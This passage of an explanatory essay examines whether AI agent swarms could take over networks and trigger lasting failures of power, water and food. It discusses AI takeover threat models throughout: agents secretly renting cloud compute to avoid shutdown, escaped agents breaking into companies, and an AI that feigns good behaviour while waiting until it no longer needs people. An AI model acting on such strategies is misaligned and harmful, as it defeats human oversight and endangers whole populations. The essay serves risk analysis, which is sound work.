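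Dhamani's objection is strong against the top row but weak against the bottom one. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact, and that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars' worth of damage. The accidents of 2024 and 2025 support his claim about the reach of such providers. They don't show how easily an attacker could take control of one, because CrowdStrike and Amazon were changing their own systems and had no defences to overcome.

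A botnet is also useful to its controller only while the internet works, so an AI that wanted to command millions of devices would need the networks between them. A takeover in Amodei's sense is therefore nearly the opposite of a worldwide communications blackout, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### The computing power a swarm needs

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the most substantial objection, which is that AI agents can be restrained in a way that botnets never could be. An ordinary botnet costs its controller very little because it runs on hijacked devices. A swarm of AI agents needs a large model, which runs on expensive computers. If the agents use a commercial model, the company that provides it can watch what they do and cut them off. If they use an open model, which anyone can download and run, no provider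 can cut them off, but someone still has to pay for the computers.

A hijacked camera can flood a website with traffic, but it can't run a leading AI model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the best current models require huge data centres, and that few places in the world could host a runaway copy (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). He thought a takeover unlikely anytime soon, but said it would seem more realistic if there were evidence that models could copy themselves onto other systems.

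Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technology, told Ortutay that an AI could rent computers from an outside cloud company, or run on them without the paying customer's knowledge. Its developer would then be unable to switch it off. Lee's objection still applies, because the outside company can also look for unexplained use of its machines and has a financial reason to do so.

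Cutting off AI agents' access to models or computing power may not end an attack. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence reported that criminals have already switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Malicious software also may not need an AI once someone has written it. Researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that could take over WeChat accounts and pass itself on to their contacts. The Mirai malware spread to hundreds of thousands of devices without AI. Cutting off a swarm's computing power would stop it from adapting to defenders' responses, but it wouldn't clean the infected machines.

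Other critics, like Willison, blamed lax security. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said that no security engineer would have allowed the system behind the Hugging Face attack to run. This is a reason to expect fewer escapes if developers learn from the attack, but relying on that means assuming that every developer with a capable enough model will learn from it.

### Since September

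No AI swarm had taken over the internet by early December 2026. This is little evidence of whether Amodei was right, because the period his warning covers doesn't begin until March 2027.

The response so far has mostly concerned how companies develop AI. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A White House accord has recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's follow-up essay also proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI.

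As a start, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found this offer inadequate almost beyond words. Two weeks is short compared with the 6 to 12 months in the warning. The evaluators may do more than the wait to reduce the risk of a rogue swarm, since they could notice poorly isolated agents before those agents reach anyone outside. None of these measures makes the networks harder to break.

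### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model has found thousands of serious software flaws. A year earlier, AI models were finding handfuls or dozens.

After someone finds a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. A large company such as Google can do this quickly, but Ortutay reports that it can take years at schools, hospitals and water treatment plants. If a water company could safely install ten fixes a week, 1,000 would take almost two years, and attackers with similar models could find and exploit the same flaws in that time.

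The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, expects AI to eventually help defenders a great deal. Its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes early systems that speed up monitoring and some repairs, but says the best results still come from pilots and controlled settings. CSIS sees a significant risk that attackers will move faster than defenders during the transition. It recommends public funding for those least able to keep up, such as local utilities and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software.

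Faster defence could also recreate the weakness behind the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike could update millions of machines within minutes because customers want quick updates from a security product. After the outage, the company began to release such updates in stages, so that a bad one would do less harm before somebody noticed. But a staged correction leaves some machines unprotected for longer, and this delay does more harm when attacks are automated and fast. ARI warns that because only a handful of companies build the leading AI models, a flaw in one model could spread to everything that other firms have built on it. If most networks came to rely on the same two or three models for protection, many would have another supplier in common.

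### Warning, coordination and repair

A communications failure would rarely kill many people by itself, but it would help a takeover by slowing down everyone trying to stop the takeover or limit the damage.

Canada had a mild version of such a failure in July 2022, when a faulty change to the network of the telecommunications company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers. Most had no service for about a day. Some couldn't call 911, and a payment system that shops across the country used stopped working. The consultancy Xona Partners, which reviewed the failure for Canada's regulator, found that Rogers's own staff depended on the same network, so they struggled to contact one another in the first hours. The company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors.

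During the repairs of July 2024, technicians could download Microsoft's tool and read the instructions because the internet was up and more than 99% of the world's Windows computers were still working. The company that had caused the problem also helped them. After a deliberate attack on communications, technicians might have no way to download a repair tool, and the attacker might undo their repairs.

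The leash Lee describes also depends on communication. To cut off a swarm of AI agents that was renting computers in several countries, someone would have to notice it, trace the machines, and persuade each provider to act, preferably within hours. The new hotline between Washington and Beijing could help only if it still worked when ordinary networks failed.

Disabling the networks would also cut AI agents off from each other. The Hugging Face agents, for instance, organised themselves through a shared message board. If a swarm needed that kind of contact, it would have a reason to leave some networks running, and people could probably use some of those too. Armed forces and emergency services also have radio systems that don't pass through the public internet.

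Most of this equipment still needs electricity from the grid. Mobile masts commonly have batteries that last a few hours, and larger telephone exchanges and data centres have generators that run until they are out of fuel. A long power cut would therefore shut down many networks even if no agent had interfered with them directly.

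## How would the loss of electricity and communications reach water, food and medicine?

A power cut lasting an evening is a nuisance, but one lasting a year could be among the worst disasters in history, mostly because reserves would run out. Water towers, fuel tanks, batteries, freezers and hospital cupboards all hold supplies that can be used in an emergency, but these last for different lengths of time.

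### How a power grid collapses

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants must generate electricity as customers use it. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, says in its *2026 Regional Risk Assessment* that supply must match demand every second. A mismatch, or a voltage outside the normal range, can wreck expensive machines. Protective equipment therefore disconnects a generator or power line before it is damaged, and the rest of the grid has to operate without it. If that pushes other machines past their limits, they disconnect too, in what is called a cascading failure.

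Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power this way at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, summarises an inquiry by 49 experts that established the sequence almost second by second. Voltage, roughly comparable to the pressure in a water pipe, rose quickly in Spain, and power plants disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Three groups of plants in the south-west, with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts, disconnected within 20 seconds. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected four seconds later.

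Those three groups had supplied only about 8% of Spain's demand, which Digital Substation gives as 25,638 megawatts. All of that demand went unmet, as did Portugal's 5,900 megawatts. Automatic defences cut off some customers to save the rest, as designed. Disconnecting customers helps when power is short, but it couldn't stop the voltage from rising, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltages.

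ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting causes rather than one, including weak voltage control and plants that reduced their output rapidly. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the day after the blackout. Some of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage needed an operator to switch it on, and the case shows how little time people have to intervene once a cascade starts. But the cascade stopped near the French border. A small area of south-west France lost power briefly, and the rest of Europe was not significantly affected.

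### What fails after the lights

The German parliament's technology assessment office produced the most detailed account of a long blackout, *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010). Its scenario is a power cut of at least two weeks across several German states. The figures for household food come from U.S. Air Force advice.

| Time without power | What happens | Source |
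|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Electric trains stop, and callers overload the mobile network | Petermann and colleagues |
| Hours | Many waterworks use up their reserves and backup power | Petermann and colleagues |
| About 4 hours | A closed refrigerator starts to warm up | U.S. Air Force |
| 1 day | Car traffic falls fast as tanks empty, farm generators run out of fuel, and medical care suffers noticeably | Petermann and colleagues |
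| 2 days | A full freezer thaws | U.S. Air Force |
| 2 to 3 days | Most food warehouses and government communication networks have lost their backup power | Petermann and colleagues |
| Several days | Shop shelves are empty, and many of the remaining open banks close | Petermann and colleagues |
| 1 week | Insulin, donated blood and dialysis fluid run short, and large numbers of people may die | Petermann and colleagues |

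The water supply fails early because electric pumps raise water from the ground, push it through treatment plants and deliver it uphill. Where a reservoir stands above the town, gravity keeps some water flowing. Elsewhere, people soon can't flush toilets, and sewage backs up or goes untreated into rivers. The danger of disease grows. The danger of fire also grows, because people cook and light their homes with open flames while firefighters have less water.

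Food runs short even though Germany's warehouses hold large stocks. Much of that food is frozen, and shops rely on frequent deliveries, but managers can't find out what each shop needs when the phones don't work. Customers can't pay either, because cash machines are down and the public can't reach the banks, even if the banks keep their own computers running on emergency power. Pigs and chickens in large sheds die within hours if ventilation stops.

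Hospitals stay open longer than most services because they have generators, so people go there when other places close. Nursing homes and dialysis centres close and send their patients to hospitals just as deliveries of medicine are stopping.

Most of these backups depend on diesel. A hospital, a waterworks and a telephone exchange may each have its own generator, but once their tanks run low, they all need deliveries from the same tanker lorries. The lorries need fuel too, and filling stations use electric pumps. Somebody then has to decide who gets the remaining fuel and tell the drivers, without a working phone network. These backups therefore share a weakness, as the three hospitals with the same security program did.

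Governments can reduce some of these effects. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells, built for wartime use, which could provide about 15 litres of water per person per day, according to Jehn in *The consequences of large scale blackouts*. That is about a tenth of normal use, but enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing. Jehn also expects towns with solar panels or other local power plants to start small grids on their own.

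Petermann and colleagues worked from expert interviews and past blackouts, without a mathematical model, and said that almost nothing could be predicted beyond the first week. The study is also sixteen years old. People now carry less cash and do more by phone, which probably makes the first days harder. Solar panels and household batteries are far more common, which helps.

### Two networks that depend on each other

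Power stations need communications for their controls, and communications need power. A blackout in Italy in 2003 led physicists to ask what such mutual dependence does to the risk of collapse, as *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) recounts. The best-known answer is by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which appeared in *Nature* the following year. Their model works like this:

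1. There are two networks, A and B, with equally many nodes. Think of power stations in A and control computers in B. Random links join the nodes within each network, *k* per node on average.
2. Each node in A depends on one node in B, and that node depends on it in return. If either fails, both do.
3. Something destroys a random share of the nodes in A, and their partners in B fail with them.
4. The damage cuts some surviving nodes off from the main connected part of their network. The model counts these as failed as well, so their partners fail.
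5. Each round of losses in one network breaks up the other a little more, until the process settles or nothing is left.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and let *S* be the share still working at the end. For a single network that depends on nothing else,

*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*)).

The term e^(−*kS*) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the working part of the network. A node therefore works if it survived the initial damage and at least one of its links leads somewhere useful. In the linked case, its partner must also have a useful link, so the bracket appears twice:

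*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*))².

Both equations always allow *S* = 0, which means total collapse. The network survives only if there is another solution. For a single network, there is one as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. For two linked networks, Buldyrev and colleagues found that *p* must be at least 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.614. A single network therefore falls apart when it loses 75% of its nodes, but the linked pair does so at about 39%. Solving the equations for *k* = 4 shows how the two cases diverge:

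| Nodes destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, each linked network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The suddenness of the collapse matters more than the threshold at which it happens. A single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the linked networks go from about a third of their nodes working to none when the initial damage rises by one percentage point. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) shows that at this point each failing node brings down one other on average, so the cascade can carry on for a long time without dying out or accelerating. With slightly more damage, each failure causes more than one other on average.

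Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which help a single network withstand random failures, make linked networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node does.

The 39% figure doesn't apply to any real grid. In the model, a node fails as soon as it loses its partner, whereas a telephone exchange has batteries and engineers can run many substations by hand. The model also treats any group of nodes outside the main cluster as dead, although a town with its own power plant can sometimes keep itself supplied. It doesn't include repairs either. These simplifications overstate the damage, but the model also leaves out the physics of electricity, which can make things worse. Spain's whole grid failed after an initial loss much smaller than 39%, because the trouble spread through voltage rather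 than broken connections. The model is better evidence for the general point that a system with many mutual dependencies may look fairly healthy shortly before it fails completely.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start, since their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a blackout, operators therefore begin with a few plants that can start unaided, such as hydroelectric dams or plants with their own diesel engines, in what is called a black start. AEMC (2025), which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, divides restoration into three stages. First, operators create small, stable islands of supply around the plants that can start themselves. They then use these islands to power up the remaining lines and power plants. Finally, they reconnect the rest of their customers.

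Each step in restoring the grid requires the same balance of supply and demand as normal operation, but with far less room for error. Connecting a suburb to a small island of restored power can overload it and cause another blackout. Operators must also synchronize two islands before joining them. Power Peak Digest reported that some of the first black starts in Spain and Portugal failed and some lines repeatedly disconnected. Even so, Portugal's transmission system was fully restored after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16. By 7 a.m. the next day, Red Eléctrica, the Spanish operator, had restored 99.95% of demand.

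Spain's neighbours still had power and could send some across the border, and almost none of its equipment was broken. Victims of a wider disaster would have neither advantage. Britain has set a standard for restoring power without help from neighbours, though no nationwide shutdown has tested whether its grid operator can meet it. From December 31, 2026, the operator must be able to restore 60% of national demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days, according to NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2025).

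Broken equipment can extend an outage from days to months or years. The hardest items to replace are large transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and lower it again near customers. According to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), manufacturers build most of them to order for one site, few factories can make them, and one can cost more than $10 million, so utilities don't keep many spares. In 2019, in calm times with working factories, an American utility waited 12 to 24 months for a domestic transformer and nearly three years for one from abroad. If many countries lost transformers together, they would all be ordering from the same few manufacturers, some of which might have no power themselves.

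### Ukraine's grid under attack

In December 2015, hackers switched off parts of the networks of three regional power companies in Ukraine, in the first publicly known cyberattack to cause a blackout. An American government team that interviewed the companies' staff reported that about 225,000 customers lost power. Workers drove to the substations and switched them back on by hand, restoring everyone's electricity within about six hours. Two months later, the companies' operations were still limited because the attackers had damaged their control systems.

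A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for a little over an hour. Engineers again restored the supply by hand. In 2022 Ukraine reported that it had foiled another attempt. The security company Mandiant later described a separate attack that year that caused a blackout during a wave of missile strikes.

Russian missiles did much more harm to Ukraine's grid than hackers did. Since October 2022, strikes have destroyed power plants and transformers across Ukraine, and people there have lived through long periods of rationed electricity. Even so, repair crews kept a national grid running through the first three winters of these strikes, with spare parts and imported power from the rest of Europe. Russia's missiles gave it far more power to destroy equipment than any hacker has shown, but the strikes still didn't cause a lasting nationwide blackout.

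Ukraine also had allies with working factories, and its older equipment made manual control easier. A newer grid with fewer staff, or one whose crews couldn't phone each other, might take longer to switch back on.

### How many people would die?

Short blackouts kill few people compared with the number affected. Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, four of them from fumes or fires as people tried to heat or light their homes or run generators. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) looked for less obvious deaths by comparing the actual total with the number expected from earlier years, weather and other factors. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, mostly among women aged 85 and over, and found no clear increase in Portugal.

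*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given a similar estimate of 147 excess deaths, but its range included zero. The excess also disappears when Konstantinoudis and Riou count the whole week. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

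Other blackouts have been deadlier. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 25% rise in deaths from causes other than accidents. If total deaths in the United States rose by 25% for a whole year, about 750,000 more people would die, or roughly 0.2% of the population. But this calculation extrapolates from a short blackout and assumes that the death rate would not climb as the year went on, which is very unlikely because food, fuel and medicine would run out.

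The claim at the other extreme is that up to 90% of Americans would die. It comes from debates about the electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that can damage electronics and power grids. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* traces the claim to a 2005 Senate hearing, where a member of a congressional commission on EMP said that an attack "might cause the deaths of 90 percent" of the population. The witness also gave the commission's estimate for a blackout of more than a year, which was "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, later cited two estimates to senators, two-thirds and 90%.

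*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* looked for a model or primary source behind the 90% figure and found neither, though it takes the danger of a long blackout seriously. The figure would leave about 34 million people alive, slightly more than the population of the United States in 1860. This comparison doesn't refute the claim, because Americans then had horses, hand tools and farming skills that most people now lack. But it shows how complete the failure would have to be, since modern Americans would start with roads, stored grain, medical knowledge and many solar panels.

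The United States harvests about 380 million tonnes of maize in a typical year, or roughly 11,000 kilocalories per person per day, and most of it goes to animal feed and fuel. Half that harvest would still contain more than twice the energy people need, so mass starvation would require a long failure to move and process food, or a much larger collapse of farming.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with five linked systems: the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. The researchers checked the model against the week-long blackouts in Venezuela in 2019. A cyberattack on the American grid that took weeks or months to repair would reduce food consumption substantially, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared them fairly. If an electromagnetic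 pulse hit most of the mainland and recovery took a year, famine would become possible.

This makes it reasonable to fear that a national blackout of a year or more would kill millions, but it is not a forecast, and it leaves open whether any event would cause such a blackout. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* covers a three-year study by the Electric Power Research Institute. The institute expected an EMP to cause a regional collapse at worst, not a national one lasting many months. Utilities fund the institute, and critics have said its earlier work underestimated the threat.

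### Feeding people without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far crop yields would fall if electricity failed worldwide and stayed off. The researchers used maps of farming around the world to work out how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, taking climate and soil into account. They then predicted yields with most of these inputs missing.

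In the first year, farmers have no electric irrigation and only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides. They can still use their tractors, because diesel stocks would cover about a year of farm work. After that, they have no tractors, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks run out |
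|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their farm production. African farms, many of which use few industrial inputs, would lose about 26% on average. But *No Place to Hide*, a 2026 review of regional resilience, predicts that regions with very few inputs would maintain their current production.

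These are estimates of what the land could yield, and the real outcome could be worse. The model leaves out modern seed varieties, which farmers might be unable to replace, and assumes that some transport continues. It also handles rice poorly, predicting higher yields without pesticides, probably because of some other difference between farms.

Yet the projected losses are smaller than one might fear, because people could eat much of the grain and soy that now feeds animals. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concluded that non-industrial methods could feed the world's population several times over. *Non food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger et al., 2016) concluded that water, sanitation, health and transport needs could also be met for nearly everyone in the short and medium term.

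Both studies show that it is physically possible for most people to survive, but they would have to learn new methods, move food to the cities and share it, while hungry and unable to phone anyone. Most of this research comes from people connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that promotes such preparations, so its conclusions aren't independent of one another. Survivors might not be able to rebuild industry, which is a harder problem than feeding them.

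### What AI adds

AI could reduce the skilled labour needed to attack infrastructure. The clearest public evidence comes from defensive research by Anthropic and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Researchers at the laboratory had Claude re-create cyberattacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant so that they could improve the plant's protection. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks.

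The experiment, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since surpassed. It measured how much time the AI saved experts who had built special tools for it and given it the task. It didn't test whether an AI could harm a real plant, where staff might notice a problem and take over the controls. Defenders can also use the saved time to test their protections more often.

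Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that in July 2026 Britain added a cyberattack on water infrastructure and an IT failure on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage to its public list of national risks. But causing a lasting, worldwide loss of electricity and water would be a much larger undertaking than attacking one plant, or even one country.

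An attacker would have to bring down many separate grids, because a collapse in one may not spread far. The Iberian collapse barely spread beyond Spain and Portugal. The attacker would have to hit almost every country within a short time, or unaffected countries would send power, fuel and spare parts. It would also have to keep the grids down while engineers tried to restart them. Cuba has had repeated nationwide blackouts since 2024, including five by the end of 2025 according to the IEA, and its engineers restarted the system each time despite old power plants and scarce fuel.

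AI would help most with the first two of these. Thousands of agents could prepare different attacks in parallel and carry them out together, which no human group has managed. They could also interfere with repairs by disrupting crews' communications or attacking again after each restart. That might turn an outage of hours into days or weeks. Blouin and colleagues' results suggest that even an outage of several months needn't cause mass starvation in a country that shares its food, although many patients who depend on hospitals, insulin or dialysis would die much sooner.

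To keep the power off for a year, an attacker would probably need to destroy equipment faster than people could repair or replace it. No publicly known cyberattack has come close to doing that to a national grid. In Ukraine, that kind of destruction took missiles and drones, so an AI attempting it would need weapons, robots or human accomplices as well as code.

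## If infrastructure failed, would people or AI last longer?

People and AI systems need different things and can go without them for different lengths of time. A power cut long enough to starve a city would also shut down the computers AI runs on. Data centres have generators, but they would compete with hospitals and waterworks for diesel.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours or days | Drinking water, warmth, medicine for the sick | Electricity and cooling |
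| Within weeks | Food, and enough order to share it | Fuel, technicians, networks between sites |
| Within years | Seed, tools and the skill to use them | New chips and spare parts, and the factories that make them |
| Smallest unit that can keep going | A village with a well, fields and firewood | Much of the world's chip industry, and whatever supplies it |

ARI divides the AI industry into model developers, data centres, chip design and manufacture, and the services that bring AI to customers. All of these rely on outside infrastructure, and no data centre can run for long without factories on other continents. People would also lose most of what they are used to if this infrastructure failed, but a village could still feed itself.

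AI's one advantage is that it can survive being switched off. A copy on a disk needs no electricity and might last for years, while people can't suspend their need for food. But somebody would have to restart the copy, and survivors who blamed an AI for the disaster might not want to.

### Why an early attack would backfire

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would also destroy itself. Power plants need crews to run them and people to make their spare parts. The chips that run AI models last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in history. A few firms in different parts of the world control each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is passed between engineers through apprenticeship rather than written down.

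A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself. But it couldn't be confident until it had tried, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice a hidden motive. It might instead persuade or force the engineers to keep working until it had learned their skills. That would mean controlling many people around the world, which AI Impacts thinks is much harder than winning over a small, selected group.

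The argument applies only to an AI that cares about the future. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, but points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources.

One reader complained that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. If chips were the only constraint, an AI might last quite a while. Suppose it had 100,000 chips and its own solar farm, and a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year. It would still have about 16,000 after ten years and 2,600 after twenty. But its cooling pumps and power equipment would probably need physical repairs much sooner, which software alone can't do.

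An AI that intends to survive therefore has a reason to wait until it can manage without people, or to spare the infrastructure it uses. Sparing only that infrastructure would be hard. An AI could in principle cut off households and keep data centres powered, but the technicians and engineers who keep the power on live in those households, and they would soon stop coming to work if they had no water at home. Waiting looks like the better plan, and as Bostrom warned, it would make the AI's good behaviour in the meantime poor evidence of its intentions.

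All of this assumes that the AI understands its own position. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 badly misjudged theirs, so an AI might misjudge its own and attack too early.

### What self-sufficiency would require

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, proposed a test for self-sufficient AI in January 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. If every human suddenly died, could the AI systems keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely? To pass, they would have to do several kinds of work with robots:

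1. Maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips they already run on.
2. Make room for more copies, at first by writing more efficient software and later by building hardware. That means mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and constructing data centres and power plants.
3. Build and repair the robots that do all this.
4. Find substitutes as materials run out, and cope with threats such as solar storms and the heat and pollution from their own industry.

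Whether such an economy would grow or run down depends on a simple comparison. Let *L* be the hours a robot works before it wears out, and let *C* be the hours of robot work needed to replace it, including the mining, chip-making and power supply behind it. The robots can sustain themselves only if

*L* > *C*.

As a hypothetical example, if a robot lasted 2,000 working hours and replacing it took 500 hours of robot labor, it could spend three-quarters of its working life on other jobs. If it lasted only 400 hours, the robot population would shrink, however intelligent the AI controlling it.

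Self-sufficiency would probably arrive by degrees. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence separates three thresholds that machines could cross in any industry:

- **Adequacy:** with all the people gone, the machines can still produce something.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

Farming hasn't reached even the first stage. Tractors and harvesters let farmers grow much more, but they would stand idle without farmers. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within several years. The production of AI, from mines to power plants, would follow once AI systems had learned the physical skills and had enough robots to operate. She writes that at supremacy in production, every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the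 world if they wanted to.

The number of people an AI needs matters long before it reaches zero. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discuss an AI that directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take tens of millions of workers, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine jams at a mine in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on tens of millions of people, though nobody has done a proper count. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough to keep the AI running.

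### Robots and factories in late 2026

About five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). A typical one is an arm fixed to the floor that repeats a limited set of movements. These robots make factories far more productive, but people still bring them parts, clear jams and repair them.

Humanoid robots could in principle take over those remaining jobs, and production is rising quickly. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments in the first half of the year at more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total. The true figure is uncertain, since Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a little over half as many. The industry report describes routine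 use of the robots at scale, whereas 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, mentions trial factory lines.

Whether the growth continues matters more than the disagreement over shipments. If the industry made 80,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled its output every year, the total would pass 10 million in 2032 and 100 million in 2036. Starting from Yu's figure would delay each date by about a year. But few industries keep doubling for a decade, and this calculation assumes that no robots wear out.

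Lee has two main doubts about robots. The first is durability. A prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days cannot replace a human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts. The second is that robots' hands are not good enough. Robots can dance fairly easily, but current ones lack the touch sensors and fine control needed to pick up a fragile object. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful.

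They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those skills by then because automating them is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

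Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% even within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He has seen robots that work well take much longer than expected to spread. Six years after he reported on delivery robots that seemed about to be everywhere, the company behind them was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

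Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. In the same conversation, Cotra mentioned a production rate of about 10,000 a year. By either count, the industry shipped more than twice that number in six months. This is only weak evidence for Cotra, because Lee also wanted to see robots become cheap and easy to repair, which shipment figures don't measure.

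More robots would also give a hostile AI more machines to control. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. Most would still need people to charge and repair them, so they could strengthen an AI without making it self-sufficient.

### Takeover without nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's best-known scenarios, the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Microscopic machines that copy themselves could quickly and secretly provide the workers, computers and power it needs to survive without people. Many people doubt that such machines are possible, and so dismiss the idea that an AI could kill everyone and survive.

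The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that all the AI needs from nanotechnology is independence from human labour, which ordinary robots could also provide. In its scenario, an AI gains control of one country while human politicians appear to govern. It builds robots there that build more robots, and attacks the rest of the world once it no longer needs people.

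According to the essay, an AI without robots could kill everyone and perish too, or rule by forcing people to work for it. Only an AI that wants to rule a world without people needs a robot economy first.

The scenario's weak point is the building stage. The essay suggests this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world's. To do that in a year, a country that started with 2% of the world economy would have to double its output about every nine weeks. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast. The essay also says the expansion would be hard to hide and that other countries could attack before it was complete.

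Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and direct people and machines in laboratories to develop something small, self-copying and partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would take decades. No such technology exists, so neither has evidence that could settle the matter.

### Could AI win by numbers?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than a skilled person. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. In his essay, on the blog Cold Takes, he considered only whether AI systems could do this, not why they would want to.

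The argument depends on training a model being far more expensive than running it. The assumptions, which Cold Takes gives in a footnote, were that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of

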